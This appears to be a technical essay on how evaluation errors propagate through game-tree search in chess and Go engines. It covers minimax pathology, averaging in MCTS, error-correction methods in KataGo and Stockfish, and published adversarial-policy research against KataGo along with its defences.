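This explanation relies on errors having light tails. Suppose one evaluation in a thousand has an enormous error, equally likely to be too high or too low, however one-sided the position is. The evaluator then gets the winner wrong in at least about one in 2,000 positions at any depth. Once ordinary errors are rarer than that, going deeper no longer makes the evaluator more reliable, and it behaves like the one in Beal's model. Beal's model is in effect a model of outliers, because its evaluator is as likely to misjudge a hopeless position as a close one.

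In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek also explains how choosing between two flawed scores can produce a better one. When two positions share a parent, the parent's true value is that of the better position. If the evaluator underrates the better position, the worse one may score higher and bring the parent's score closer to the truth. If the evaluator overrates the worse position too much, the parent's score becomes less accurate. Luštrek argues that the helpful case is more common, so each level of minimax reduces the error a little.

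A calculation with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 shows the size of the effect. If the siblings' true values are one unit apart, the typical (root mean square) error of the parent's score is 0.89. If the siblings are equally good, the typical error stays at exactly 1, but the parent's score is too high by 0.56 on average, and the error varies around that average with a standard deviation of only 0.83. The variation matters more than the average when a program compares moves, because an error that every move shares doesn't affect the choice.

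Pathology returns in Luštrek's model under three conditions: few distinct scores, many moves per position, and little dependence between nearby positions. Each level of minimax keeps one score out of $b$ and tends to eliminate the very high and very low ones. If the evaluator can give only a few different scores, soon only two are left, and the model becomes the same as Beal's. More moves per position speed this up. Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, adds that similarity between nearby positions slows it down.

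Even a game that benefits from search overall can contain pathological positions, where search does harm. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that every game both players can win contains such positions, because some positions have only losing moves. They report that Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions they tested, although search still helped in the endgames as a whole. The African board game Kalah was the first real game in which the researchers consistently found pathology, provided that players had enough moves to choose from.

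Wilson and colleagues tried to make a search avoid such places. Their program estimates the error rate of each backed-up score and uses the direct evaluation instead when that is more reliable. On the board-cutting game with 10% random errors, it was the only one of three methods that didn't get worse with depth. But it assumes that errors are independent. It also can't use alpha-beta to skip moves, so in a game like chess it would search less deeply than an ordinary engine.

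### The king-and-rook experiment

In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko followed known errors through a real game. They used the chess ending of king and rook against king, in which White tries to give checkmate as quickly as possible and Black tries to delay it. A database gives the exact number of moves to mate for every position, which serves as the true value. Without mirror images and rotations, the database has 28,056 positions. In 25,233 of them, White needs between 1 and 16 moves. In the rest, Black is already mated or has a draw.

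The researchers added normally distributed noise to this perfect evaluator's move counts, using standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves. Each position kept the same error throughout a run, as it would with a neural network. The researchers then computed each position's minimax value for search depths up to 32 half-moves, enough to reach mate from any position.

The search scored stalemates and lost rooks exactly, but not checkmates. Even positions where Black was already mated had noisy scores, so a deep search couldn't replace noisy scores with exact ones simply by reaching mate.

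At first sight, search helped little. With noise below 3 moves, the typical error of the backed-up scores fell slightly, stayed the same or grew, and with more noise it always grew. Search also made the scores too optimistic for White. Although the original noise was symmetric, the backed-up scores put mate too early at every noise level. Most of this bias appeared between no search and a search of two half-moves, and the bias grew with the noise.

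The bias arises because White chooses the move with the fewest predicted moves to mate, and that prediction is often too low.

The typical error hides an improvement because it combines bias with variation. If $\sigma$ is the root mean square error, $\beta$ the average error and $\sigma'$ the standard deviation of the errors around that average, then

$$\sigma^2=\beta^2+\sigma'^2 .$$

Sadikov and colleagues also calculated $\sigma'$. With noise below 3 moves, $\sigma'$ fell sharply as the search got deeper and then levelled off. With more noise, it fell at first and later rose again. So although the scores as a whole moved further from the true values, they became more accurate relative to one another at moderate noise levels.

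To test the effect on actual play, the researchers played out all 25,233 positions against a perfect defender. White followed the noisy scores, with a simple rule against repeating positions. With a noise level of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without any search. At the other noise levels below 3 moves, deeper search brought White closer to the fastest mate until the improvement levelled off. With noise above 3 moves, White couldn't give mate within the 50 moves allowed.

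This is a direct observation of regressional Goodhart in a game tree. The researchers created the errors themselves, without regard to how good a position was, so the bias can't come from the evaluator changing at extreme scores. Selection alone made the chosen moves look better than they were, as in the optimizer's curse, and play still improved. Pearl's claim that real games only mask the damage is partly right here, because minimax distorted the scores but mostly preserved the order of the moves.

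Sadikov and colleagues tested only normally distributed noise. At the highest level, the noise was larger than the whole range of true values, so the evaluator gave almost no information about any position. An evaluator that is accurate almost everywhere but wildly wrong in a few positions is very different. Adding an error of 30 moves to one position in a thousand would have created about 28 outliers, and the experiment could then have shown how often White headed for them.

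They also inferred from averages over the whole ending that the bias was similar for all moves. The bias may vary more in a full game. A position with ten equally good continuations gives the search ten chances to find a lucky error, while a position with one legal move gives it only one. Minimax would then favor positions with many options over positions with few, even if their true values are the same.

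### What an opponent's replies do to an outlier

A bad move can look good because the evaluator makes a huge error on a position that follows it. But in minimax, a losing move gets a high score only if every refutation (a reply that exploits the mistake) looks good for the player who made the losing move. If even one refutation gets an accurate score, the losing move gets a low score, because minimax scores a move by the opponent's best reply.

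In the two-move example, looking one half-move ahead in a lost position gave a 19% error rate. Suppose the search looks one half-move further and the opponent has two refutations to each losing move. The search accepts a losing move only if it misjudges both refutations, which has a 1% chance of happening. The chance of accepting at least one of the two losing moves is $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%. If each losing move has one refutation and one bad reply, the error rate is 17%.

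The numbers are much more extreme for outliers. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a refutation one time in a thousand, and a losing move has $r$ refutations. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misjudges all the refutations is at most $0.001^r$. If the errors always occur together, the chance is one in a thousand for any $r$. The middle column of the table assumes that one misjudgement in a hundred has a cause that affects all the refutations.

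| Refutations | Independent errors | 1% of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a small share of errors common to all the refutations removes most of the protection that having several refutations provides. With three refutations, the losing move is about 10,000 times as likely to get through as it would be with independent errors, and adding more hardly helps.

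A long search contains millions of losing moves, so it will occasionally find one whose refutations all fail. To affect the engine's choice, however, the error has to survive the opponent's turns higher up in the tree as well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the engine takes a lost position for a won one. If it has $b$ losing moves there, each with $r$ refutations, then after two more half-moves of search this chance is roughly

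$$\varepsilon' = b\,\varepsilon^{\,r}$$

as long as errors are rare and independent. With 30 moves and three refutations each, an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a hundred million. With two refutations, it falls to three in 100,000. With only one, it rises to 3%, and two further half-moves bring it to nearly 60%. Isolated outliers therefore disappear quickly where the opponent has several ways to punish a mistake, and spread where there is only one.

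Beal designed locked-value search around a related idea. It keeps searching until at least two moves support the result for each side, so no single wrong evaluation can change the score at the top of the tree.

Outliers can also hide a good move. After a winning move, all of the opponent's replies should lose. If the opponent has 30 replies and the evaluator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging each, there is about a 3% chance that at least one looks like a refutation and the engine rejects the winning move. This matters when no other move wins. If three moves win, the chance of rejecting all three is less than 1 in 30,000, assuming independent errors. So in minimax, isolated outliers should make an engine miss wins more often than they make it blunder suddenly.

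This reasoning fits an older theoretical result by Schrüfer, cited by Sadikov and colleagues, that an evaluator must almost never underrate a position for the player to move if it is to avoid pathology. An evaluator that underrates a position for the player to move overrates it for the opponent, who has just chosen to enter it, so selection favors these errors.

The protection thus depends on whether an evaluator misjudges several refutations together, which it probably often does. Wilson and colleagues warn that an ordinary evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions after it too. Kaindl makes the same point about chess, where each move changes only some of the relationships between the pieces. Haque likewise attributes Leela's longest failures to values that were wrong throughout a subtree.

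The similarity between neighboring positions therefore protects a search against isolated errors, because it gives players several good moves at a time. But it also means that an evaluator that misjudges a feature in one position will probably misjudge it in neighboring ones. If an evaluator that counts material wrongly scores a locked position as won for the side with an extra queen, it will make the same mistake after every reply that keeps the position locked. Search corrects the error only if it reaches a position whose result is known exactly, or finds a line that changes the feature, for example by opening the position or exchanging the queen.

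A list of an evaluator's largest errors is therefore not enough to predict how they will affect the search result. An error of 1.9 on one isolated position may never reach the top of the tree, while an error of 0.5 on every position with a certain pawn structure can pass through the whole search unchanged.

### Do errors cancel between the players?

Choosing the highest of several flawed estimates can also cause errors in programs that act alone. In Q-learning, a program estimates each action's value by adding the immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the actions available next. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the program passes the overestimate back when it updates the values of earlier actions. Boige and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Hado van Hasselt for this problem.

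Boige and colleagues hypothesize that two-player games are less vulnerable to accumulating errors because the players have opposite interests. If the program overrates a position for one player, it underrates it for the other, so errors may alternate in sign from one move to the next instead of building up in the same direction. They propose this to explain why their training method was stable, but they didn't test it.

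A simple calculation shows what the hypothesis would mean. Suppose that choosing the best option adds an overestimate of $m$ at every step. For a program acting alone, the total after $n$ steps is $nm$. In a game, the value for the player to move is the negative of the opponent's, so the overestimate $B_n$ follows

$$B_n=m-B_{n-1}.$$

The game program's bias starts at zero and then alternates between $m$ and 0, where $m$ is the average overestimate from picking the highest-scoring option at one step. With ten equally good options and new errors of standard deviation 1 at each step, $m$ is 1.54. After six steps, the single-agent program would overestimate by 9.2, while the game program would have no bias.

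The king-and-rook experiment supports only part of this. In the calculation, a single program's bias would keep growing at its initial rate, but the bias in the experiment didn't. Black selects the highest number of moves to mate, which should push the scores the other way, but this didn't remove the bias. Sadikov and colleagues explain that Black can only pick from the scores available, and most of these already contain White's bias.

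The two choices also don't shift the scores equally, because the search adds no new errors between them. Suppose each side has ten equally good moves and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. White's choice lowers the scores by 1.54 on average and makes them more alike. Black then picks the highest of ten such scores, which is still about 0.7 too low on average, so Black's choice undoes only about half the bias. In the king-and-rook ending, Black's choice should undo even less, since a lone king has at most eight moves and White often has many more. Training differs because the network adds new approximation errors after each round of learning, which may bring it closer to the alternating case.

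The direction of the bias depends on which player makes the last choice before the evaluation. In the king-and-rook experiment, White always made that choice, so every line was biased in the same direction. Chess engines search some lines more deeply than others. If one line ends after White's choice and another after Black's, their scores may have opposite biases, and comparing them could favor the wrong move even if all the errors are small and light-tailed. Sadikov and colleagues suggested testing searches that mix even and odd depths in this way.

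## Does averaging evaluations protect a search better than taking the best one?

MCTS averages the evaluations below a move, while alpha-beta returns just one of them. In 2017, Silver and colleagues suggested that this difference helps AlphaZero. A neural network can represent more than a weighted sum of features can, but it may also make odd mistakes. They thought these mistakes tend to cancel when a search averages over a large subtree, while minimax carries the biggest ones to the root. At the time, alpha-beta programs with neural evaluators couldn't yet compete with those that used faster, handcrafted ones. Silver and colleagues reported no experiment that changed only how the search combined scores, so the claim rests mostly on reasoning.

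### Scoring one tree in two ways

Suppose I have just made a move in a chess game. My opponent has three replies and I have three answers to each, so a short search ends in nine positions. On a scale from −1 to +1, where higher is better for me, an evaluator that predicted average results accurately would give these scores:

| Opponent's reply | Scores after my three answers |
|---|---|
| Knight check | −0.6, −0.7, −0.8 |
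| Rook move | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Pawn move | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

In minimax, I pick the best answer in each row, which leaves −0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. My opponent then picks the knight check, which has the lowest of these scores, so my move is worth −0.6. The plain average of the nine scores is −0.13. Next, I add some errors to the scores.

| Error | Minimax | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −0.13 |
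| The −0.8 after the knight check becomes 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| The 0.1 after the pawn move becomes 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
| All nine scores are 0.3 too high | −0.3 | 0.17 |

An outlier after the knight check hides the refutation, raising the minimax score by 0.8 but the average by only 0.19. Silver and colleagues described this danger, and it would be worse if the check were my opponent's only reply, because the minimax score would then rise by the full 0.9. An outlier of the same size after the pawn move doesn't affect the minimax score, since my opponent has no reason to play that move, but it still raises the average by 0.09. An outlier changes the minimax score only if it changes a choice that matters, but it always shifts the average a little.

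Neither method helps when all nine scores are too high. Both results are then off by exactly 0.3.

A real MCTS gives more visits, and therefore more weight, to good moves for each side, so most visits would go to the knight check and my best answer to it. If that answer received 90% of the visits and the other eight positions shared the rest, the average would be −0.55, close to the minimax value.

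MCTS often returns to an outlier scored at 0.9, because it favors moves with high scores. But the 0.9 enters the average only once, and each further visit evaluates a new position below it. If 99 of these average −0.8, the outlier's average falls to −0.78. If the network also overrates the positions below, the average stays high. Alpha-beta also depends on accurate evaluations of later positions, because a deeper search replaces the 0.9 with a score from further down.

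### The price of averaging

Even with no evaluation errors, the plain average in the example was 0.47 too high, because it gave the two harmless replies as much weight as the one refutation. MCTS corrects this as visits concentrate on the refutation, but that takes time.

A Go player, moha, describes the delay in *On the accuracy of winrates*. After a few thousand visits, move A has a win rate of 70% and move B has 65%. The search then finds a refutation that makes A worth only 30%. Suppose A has 4,000 visits and B has 2,000. If the search keeps exploring A and every new evaluation is 30%, A's average takes 571 visits to drop to 65%, whereas minimax would lower A's score at once. B then needs another 2,571 visits to match A's total. The program usually plays the move with the most visits, so if time runs out first, it plays A even though its search has found the refutation.

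A reply in the same thread suggests growing the tree with MCTS and choosing the final move with alpha-beta. The alpha-beta search would use only positions that have enough evaluated positions below them, to avoid trusting a single bad evaluation. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom had proposed a gradual version that averages when a position has few simulations and moves towards minimax as the number grows.

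Coulom's simulations estimated a position's value by playing out random continuations and averaging the results. Repeating a simulation gives a different result each time, so part of the error is random, and averaging removes that part. A neural network has no such randomness, so averaging its evaluations helps only if it makes different errors on different positions.

The benefit depends on how strongly those errors are correlated. If each has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ errors has variance

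$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging a thousand evaluations shrinks the typical error to about 3% of its original size if the errors are uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.05 between errors raises that figure to 23%, no better than averaging 20 independent evaluations, and adding a million more evaluations would hardly lower it.

AlphaGo Zero randomly rotated or reflected the Go board before each evaluation. This made its errors less alike, because the network had different biases for different orientations and the search averaged over them. Chess doesn't have these symmetries, because pawns move in one direction and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero omitted this step for every game it learned, including Go.

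### Stockfish's record with a neural evaluator

Championship results offer a rough test of whether a neural network's worst errors harm minimax search. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) describes a 200-game final in which Leela beat a version of Stockfish that still used a handcrafted evaluator. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network later that year and removed the handcrafted evaluator in Stockfish 16.1.

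Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists nine Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) finals between Stockfish and Leela from August 2020 to September 2025. Stockfish won all nine, with a combined 227 wins, 129 losses and 544 draws, a lead of about 38 Elo points. In January 2026 it also beat Leela 13–9 in the final of a separate TCEC cup.

Leela didn't reach the next championship final, which ended in April 2026. It came third in the qualifying league with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newer engine called Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Reckless also uses alpha-beta with a neural evaluator. Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the final.

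These results make it hard to believe that minimax regularly carries a neural network's worst errors to the top of the tree, because an engine that searches hundreds of millions of positions per second should then suffer badly from them. But the results compare whole engines. Stockfish evaluates far more positions than Leela with a much smaller network, and the two run on different kinds of hardware. Programming errors also affect the results. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost one drawn game on time, probably because of a bug.

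Small samples can suggest the opposite. In the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026), one user notes that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying league. Blass replies that the league has too few games to be meaningful. Reckless and Stockfish played eight games against each other there, and eight games between Leela and Stockfish couldn't reveal a difference of 38 points.

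Stockfish's evaluator also isn't independent of Leela's. A strong Leela network rescored the training positions for Stockfish 19, so Stockfish's small network was partly trained to match a larger one and may share some of its errors. Stockfish's success therefore doesn't show that minimax works with any neural evaluator, or that it works better than averaging. A fair comparison would use the same network and the same number of evaluations for both methods.

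### Settling captures before evaluating

Alpha-beta engines are also designed to avoid bad evaluations before minimax uses them. If a search stops just after White's queen takes a pawn protected by another pawn, an evaluator that counts material puts White one pawn ahead. One half-move later, Black takes the queen and White is eight pawns down, so the evaluation was off by nine pawns.

Such errors would be common if a search always stopped at a fixed depth. The search would also tend to select them, because the player who moves last could improve the score by capturing any piece, protected or not. An engine therefore runs a quiescence search at the end of each line. The player to move can either accept the current evaluation or try a capture. If the player captures, the opponent gets the same choice, and the search continues until no capture improves the score. Silver and colleagues explain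 that Stockfish's developers considered the raw evaluation accurate only in quiet positions, which have no unresolved captures or checks.

Madsen (2021), in *Quiescence Search doesn't improve strength*, responds to a test by another engine developer, lithander. Adding quiescence search to an engine that only counted material gained 50 Elo points. Adding bonuses for pieces on good squares gained 200. Adding both gained 500 in games against the original version, so quiescence search added 300 points once the evaluation included the square bonuses. These were very simple engines, so the figures are weak evidence of how much quiescence search helps Stockfish today.

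The pawn-grabbing error is large, and minimax selects for it. But the board shows when the error will occur and in which direction, so a simple rule can remove most of it.

### Learning the network's bias during a search

Other errors need a more general method. Suppose the network rates the first move of a Go tactic highly, but the stones die ten moves later. The same tactic can come up in thousands of branches, after different moves elsewhere on the board. If the network overrates that move every time, an ordinary search has to discover the problem again in each branch.

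KataGo's documentation describes a correction that learns from earlier branches. When the search has looked below a position, it compares the network's score $v_i$ with the average score of the subtree, $q_i$. The difference

$$e_i=v_i-q_i$$

is an estimate of the network's error, on the assumption that a deeper search is usually more accurate.

KataGo then groups positions that have the same local situation. They must agree on who moved last, where the last two moves were, and the 5×5 pattern around the last move, including which stones the opponent could capture immediately. They must also agree on any point where the rule against immediate recapture forbids a move. For each group $B$, KataGo calculates a weighted average of the estimated errors,

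$$\bar e_B=\frac{\sum_{i\in B} n_i^{0.8}\,e_i}{\sum_{i\in B} n_i^{0.8}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of visits below position $i$. Better-explored positions count for more. When the search reaches another position in the group, it subtracts 0.35 times this average from the network's score and uses the result in its usual averages.

For example, suppose the network overrated a tactic by 0.30 in a branch with 100 visits and by 0.10 in one with 10 visits. The weighted average error is 0.27. If the network evaluates the next such position at 0.50, KataGo lowers that to about 0.40. The correction changes as the search continues, and KataGo applies the new correction to earlier positions when it visits them again.

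KataGo's developer reports that this makes the program 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, enough to score 54–59% against a version without it. Older Go programs also shared information between branches, but most of their methods stopped helping once neural networks arrived. The developer says this is because those methods shared estimates of how good a move was, which a network can judge better from the whole board, whereas KataGo shares only the network's error.

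The correction would be useless if errors were independent. Past errors would then say nothing about the next one, and subtracting their average would only add noise. Suppose instead that the errors in a group have mean zero and correlation $\rho$, and that the subtree scores are exact. The best fraction of an average of $m$ past errors to subtract is

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

KataGo's factor of 0.35 would be about right for a correlation of 0.05 if there were ten past errors, or for a correlation of 0.35 if there were only one. So KataGo's improvement is evidence that errors are correlated, but not that the correlation is strong. If the correlation extends to the other positions below a move, even a weak one limits how much averaging can help.

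### Predicting how large an error will be

KataGo also weights each evaluation roughly in inverse proportion to the uncertainty its network predicts for it. Suppose one position scores 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3 and another scores 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The plain average is 0.4, but if the second score counts three times as much, the average is 0.3. A limit on the weights prevents one evaluation with very low predicted uncertainty from dominating the average.

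The developer released this weighting together with a change that makes the search explore more widely where the evaluations vary a lot. The two changes together gained about 75 Elo points over the previous version, or about 50 if that version had used the best fixed amount of exploration. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the weighting alone.

The bias correction works if similar positions have errors in the same direction, whereas the weighting can work even if the direction is random, as long as the network can recognise positions where errors tend to be large. The weighting can't protect against a position the network misjudges confidently, because KataGo would give that evaluation extra weight.

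KataGo's developer trains the network to predict squared errors, using a penalty that limits the influence of extreme outliers. This hints that the errors have heavy tails, or at least that the developer wanted to guard against outliers. But the network predicts errors in the final score as well as in the winning chances. The final score can change by dozens of points when a large group of stones dies, so the precaution may have little to do with the values KataGo uses to choose moves.

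KataGo also deliberately uses positions it underrates. It trains a second set of move probabilities mainly on positions where the next few turns went much better than the network expected. Using these probabilities to guide the search adds about 40 to 90 points. The developer isn't sure why, but one hypothesis is that they steer the search toward surprising tactics, which it can then check. If so, KataGo benefits from optimism when choosing which moves to examine, even though overly optimistic evaluations would make the search less accurate.

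### Correction history in Stockfish

Stockfish uses a similar method with minimax instead of averaging. Viz (2024), who wrote Stockfish's version, credits the idea to the developer of Caissa, another chess engine, in *@Discord guys*. Stockfish records how far search results differ from the evaluator's scores for a given pawn structure, then uses those differences to adjust the evaluator's score when it meets the same structure again. According to a tutorial on Lichess, this works because positions with similar features often have errors of about the same size.

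If the evaluator gives White an advantage of 1.0 in several positions with the same locked pawns, but searching them gives only 0.6, Stockfish lowers its score for the next position with those pawns. According to the developer's note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, the first version of this correction gave deeper searches more influence and left out some results that depended on captures. It also limited the adjustment to 32 of the engine's internal units, so it couldn't fully correct larger errors.

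There are too many pawn structures to store separately, so Stockfish identifies each by part of a numerical code. Unrelated structures sometimes share an entry, which makes the corrections noisier, but the corrections still improve play.

Later versions added more groups. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, introduced corrections based on the positions of other pieces, such as the knights and bishops together with the kings. Tutkun (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241012-1430*, added one based on the last two moves, much like KataGo's groups. A change by Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, resembles KataGo's uncertainty weighting. Stockfish normally skips a line when the evaluation is good enough by a fixed margin. Monroe made this margin depend on the correction history, so the engine skips lines less readily where its evaluator has been unreliable.

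The table gives results from the developers' tests, in which the new version played the old one. The Elo gains are calculated from the wins and losses and have margins of error of about one to three points.

| Change | Games | Wins | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections by pawn structure | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 1.6 |
| Corrections by other pieces | 10,626 | 2,826 | 2,560 | 8.7 |
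| Pruning margin based on corrections | 125,994 | 32,199 | 31,695 | 1.4 |
| Corrections shared between 64 threads | 15,504 | 4,045 | 3,826 | 4.9 |

These estimated gains are probably somewhat too high. The developers stop a test once the evidence is strong enough, and they keep the changes that pass, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. Xu also retuned the weights of the existing corrections, which may account for part of the 8.7 points.

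One of Xu's groupings, based on kings, rooks and queens, apparently predicted little that the others didn't already cover. Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed it four months after Xu included it and slightly strengthened the others, and Stockfish passed a test designed to detect a loss of strength.

The last row of the table comes from *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (anematode, 2025). Stockfish runs many parallel searches, called threads, and each used to keep its own corrections. With sharing, threads can use each other's corrections for a pawn structure. In tests at the same fast speed, the gain from sharing rose from about 2 points with 8 threads to about 11 with 256. Part of the gain may come from the larger shared table of corrections, which should have fewer accidental overlaps. But sharing would hardly help if errors in one part of the search were unrelated to errors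 elsewhere.

KataGo and Stockfish both improve when they correct a new evaluation using past errors from similar positions, even though they play different games, use very different networks and combine scores in different ways. This is good evidence that part of the error is systematic and predictable, rather than independent noise with a light or heavy tail.

The corrections are much weaker evidence about extreme outliers. They work best on errors that happen often enough for a search to learn from them, and a small gain in Elo could come from many slight improvements or a few large ones. They may still help with one serious kind of error. Stockfish 18's announcement credits correction history and other search changes with a much better evaluation of fortresses, positions where the side with less material can still hold a draw, such as the locked position with a useless extra queen.

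Both engines measure the error in a score by comparing it with the result of a deeper search, not with the true value, so they can't correct an error that the deeper search also makes. In the Go endgame C.3, for example, KataGo still underrated White's chances even in very long searches.

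## Do adversarial attacks prove that extreme outliers exist?

An opponent can expose an error that even a deep search makes if it exploits that error to win games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Training the stronger of their two main adversaries took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Yet a Go novice on the team beat the adversary, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server.

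These results prove that KataGo's evaluator can make errors close to the largest possible, but they don't show how often such errors occur when nobody is trying to cause them.

### How an adversary beats KataGo

The adversary has the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but it learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of games against itself. When its search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network to predict the reply. It can therefore find bad moves that work because KataGo answers them badly. It has no access to the network's weights, and it can only make legal moves.

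A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind. In a sample of 250 games, the network always put KataGo's winning chance above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that this attack depends on an unusual computer scoring rule, which counts hopeless stones as alive unless the opponent has captured them. KataGo would have won under the usual human scoring, but it had trained and was playing under the computer rule, so its prediction was still wrong. Banning early passes stopped this adversary completely.

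The researchers then trained the stronger adversary against KataGo with that ban in place. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, then captures the whole ring and wins. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move until move 189. KataGo's network typically gave it a winning chance above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

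Much of that confidence is correct under perfect play, because KataGo really is winning until its last chance to save the ring. In two samples of 25 games, that chance came on average only about six to eight moves before the capture. The evaluator is therefore wrong about the perfect-play result only briefly, but it overestimates KataGo's practical chances for much longer, because KataGo nearly always loses to this opponent from positions that a good amateur would win.

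The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed in only one or two stones, one with a complete ring and the other with a gap in it. The best move, the fate of every group and the score were the same or nearly the same in both positions, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

The error also occurs on other boards and in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs that normally beat the best humans. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous handicap. Nobody could learn a strategy like this if the errors were scattered at random over unrelated positions.

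### What happened when KataGo searched more

With a million visits per move, KataGo lost 82% of its games to the ring adversary, and with ten million it lost 72%. Each figure comes from only 50 games. As in Leela's chess endings, more search reduced the failures.

A longer search might help KataGo without improving its judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches longer, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. To test its judgement directly, the researchers took ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win a game it went on to lose, and varied how much it searched.

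| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search corrects this error, but slowly, and the adversary can adapt. After training against deeper searches, it set traps that closed about two moves earlier. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five. This fits the argument about refutations, because almost every line the search examines contains the same ring, and so the same error, until the search reaches the capture.

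### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

Lan and colleagues looked for misjudged positions without playing against the program. They took positions from existing games and added one or two stones where the stones shouldn't affect the result. They used KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the winning chances had changed by no more than ten percentage points. They then looked for positions where the program under test misjudged the winning chances by at least 50 points.

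Adding two stones produced such a position in every game tried against KataGo's network without search. When the required error was raised to 90 points, the attack still succeeded in 62% of games. With 50 simulations of search and the 50-point threshold, the success rate fell to 58% of 19 games.

An attack succeeded if it found one bad position among the roughly 600,000 candidates that an average game provided, so the 58% figure is not the share of altered positions that KataGo misjudged. The number of positions tested better indicates how common the errors were. In the same 19 games, the attack tested about 1,000 positions per game against KataGo without search, and about 76,000 against KataGo with 50 simulations. These errors are rare, but a search that evaluates millions of positions could encounter many of them if its positions resembled the altered ones.

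Very small searches may have made KataGo's moves worse. When the attack added one stone and tried to provoke a losing move, it succeeded in 84% of games against the network alone, 100% with 5 simulations and 21% with 50. The first two figures differ by only three games, so this is weak evidence that a short search can rely on bad evaluations that a longer search corrects.

Wang and colleagues point out that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and an added stone makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found evidence for this when they averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the move history, which reduced the one-stone attack's success rate from 84% of games to 58%. They also used a stronger KataGo rather than perfect play as their standard of truth, so they would miss any error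 that the stronger KataGo shared.

A program's playing strength is a poor guide to errors of this kind. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, but Lan and colleagues found its evaluations easier to mislead than Leela Zero's. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) similarly reports that card-game programs closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them, though the researchers trained only one such opponent for each defence.

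### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the new network with 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

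Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo's later networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first of these two, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training an adversary. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails when the groups are large.

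The table shows the success of ring attacks that the researchers trained for each version. The result for December 2023 with 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Version of the program | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
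| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
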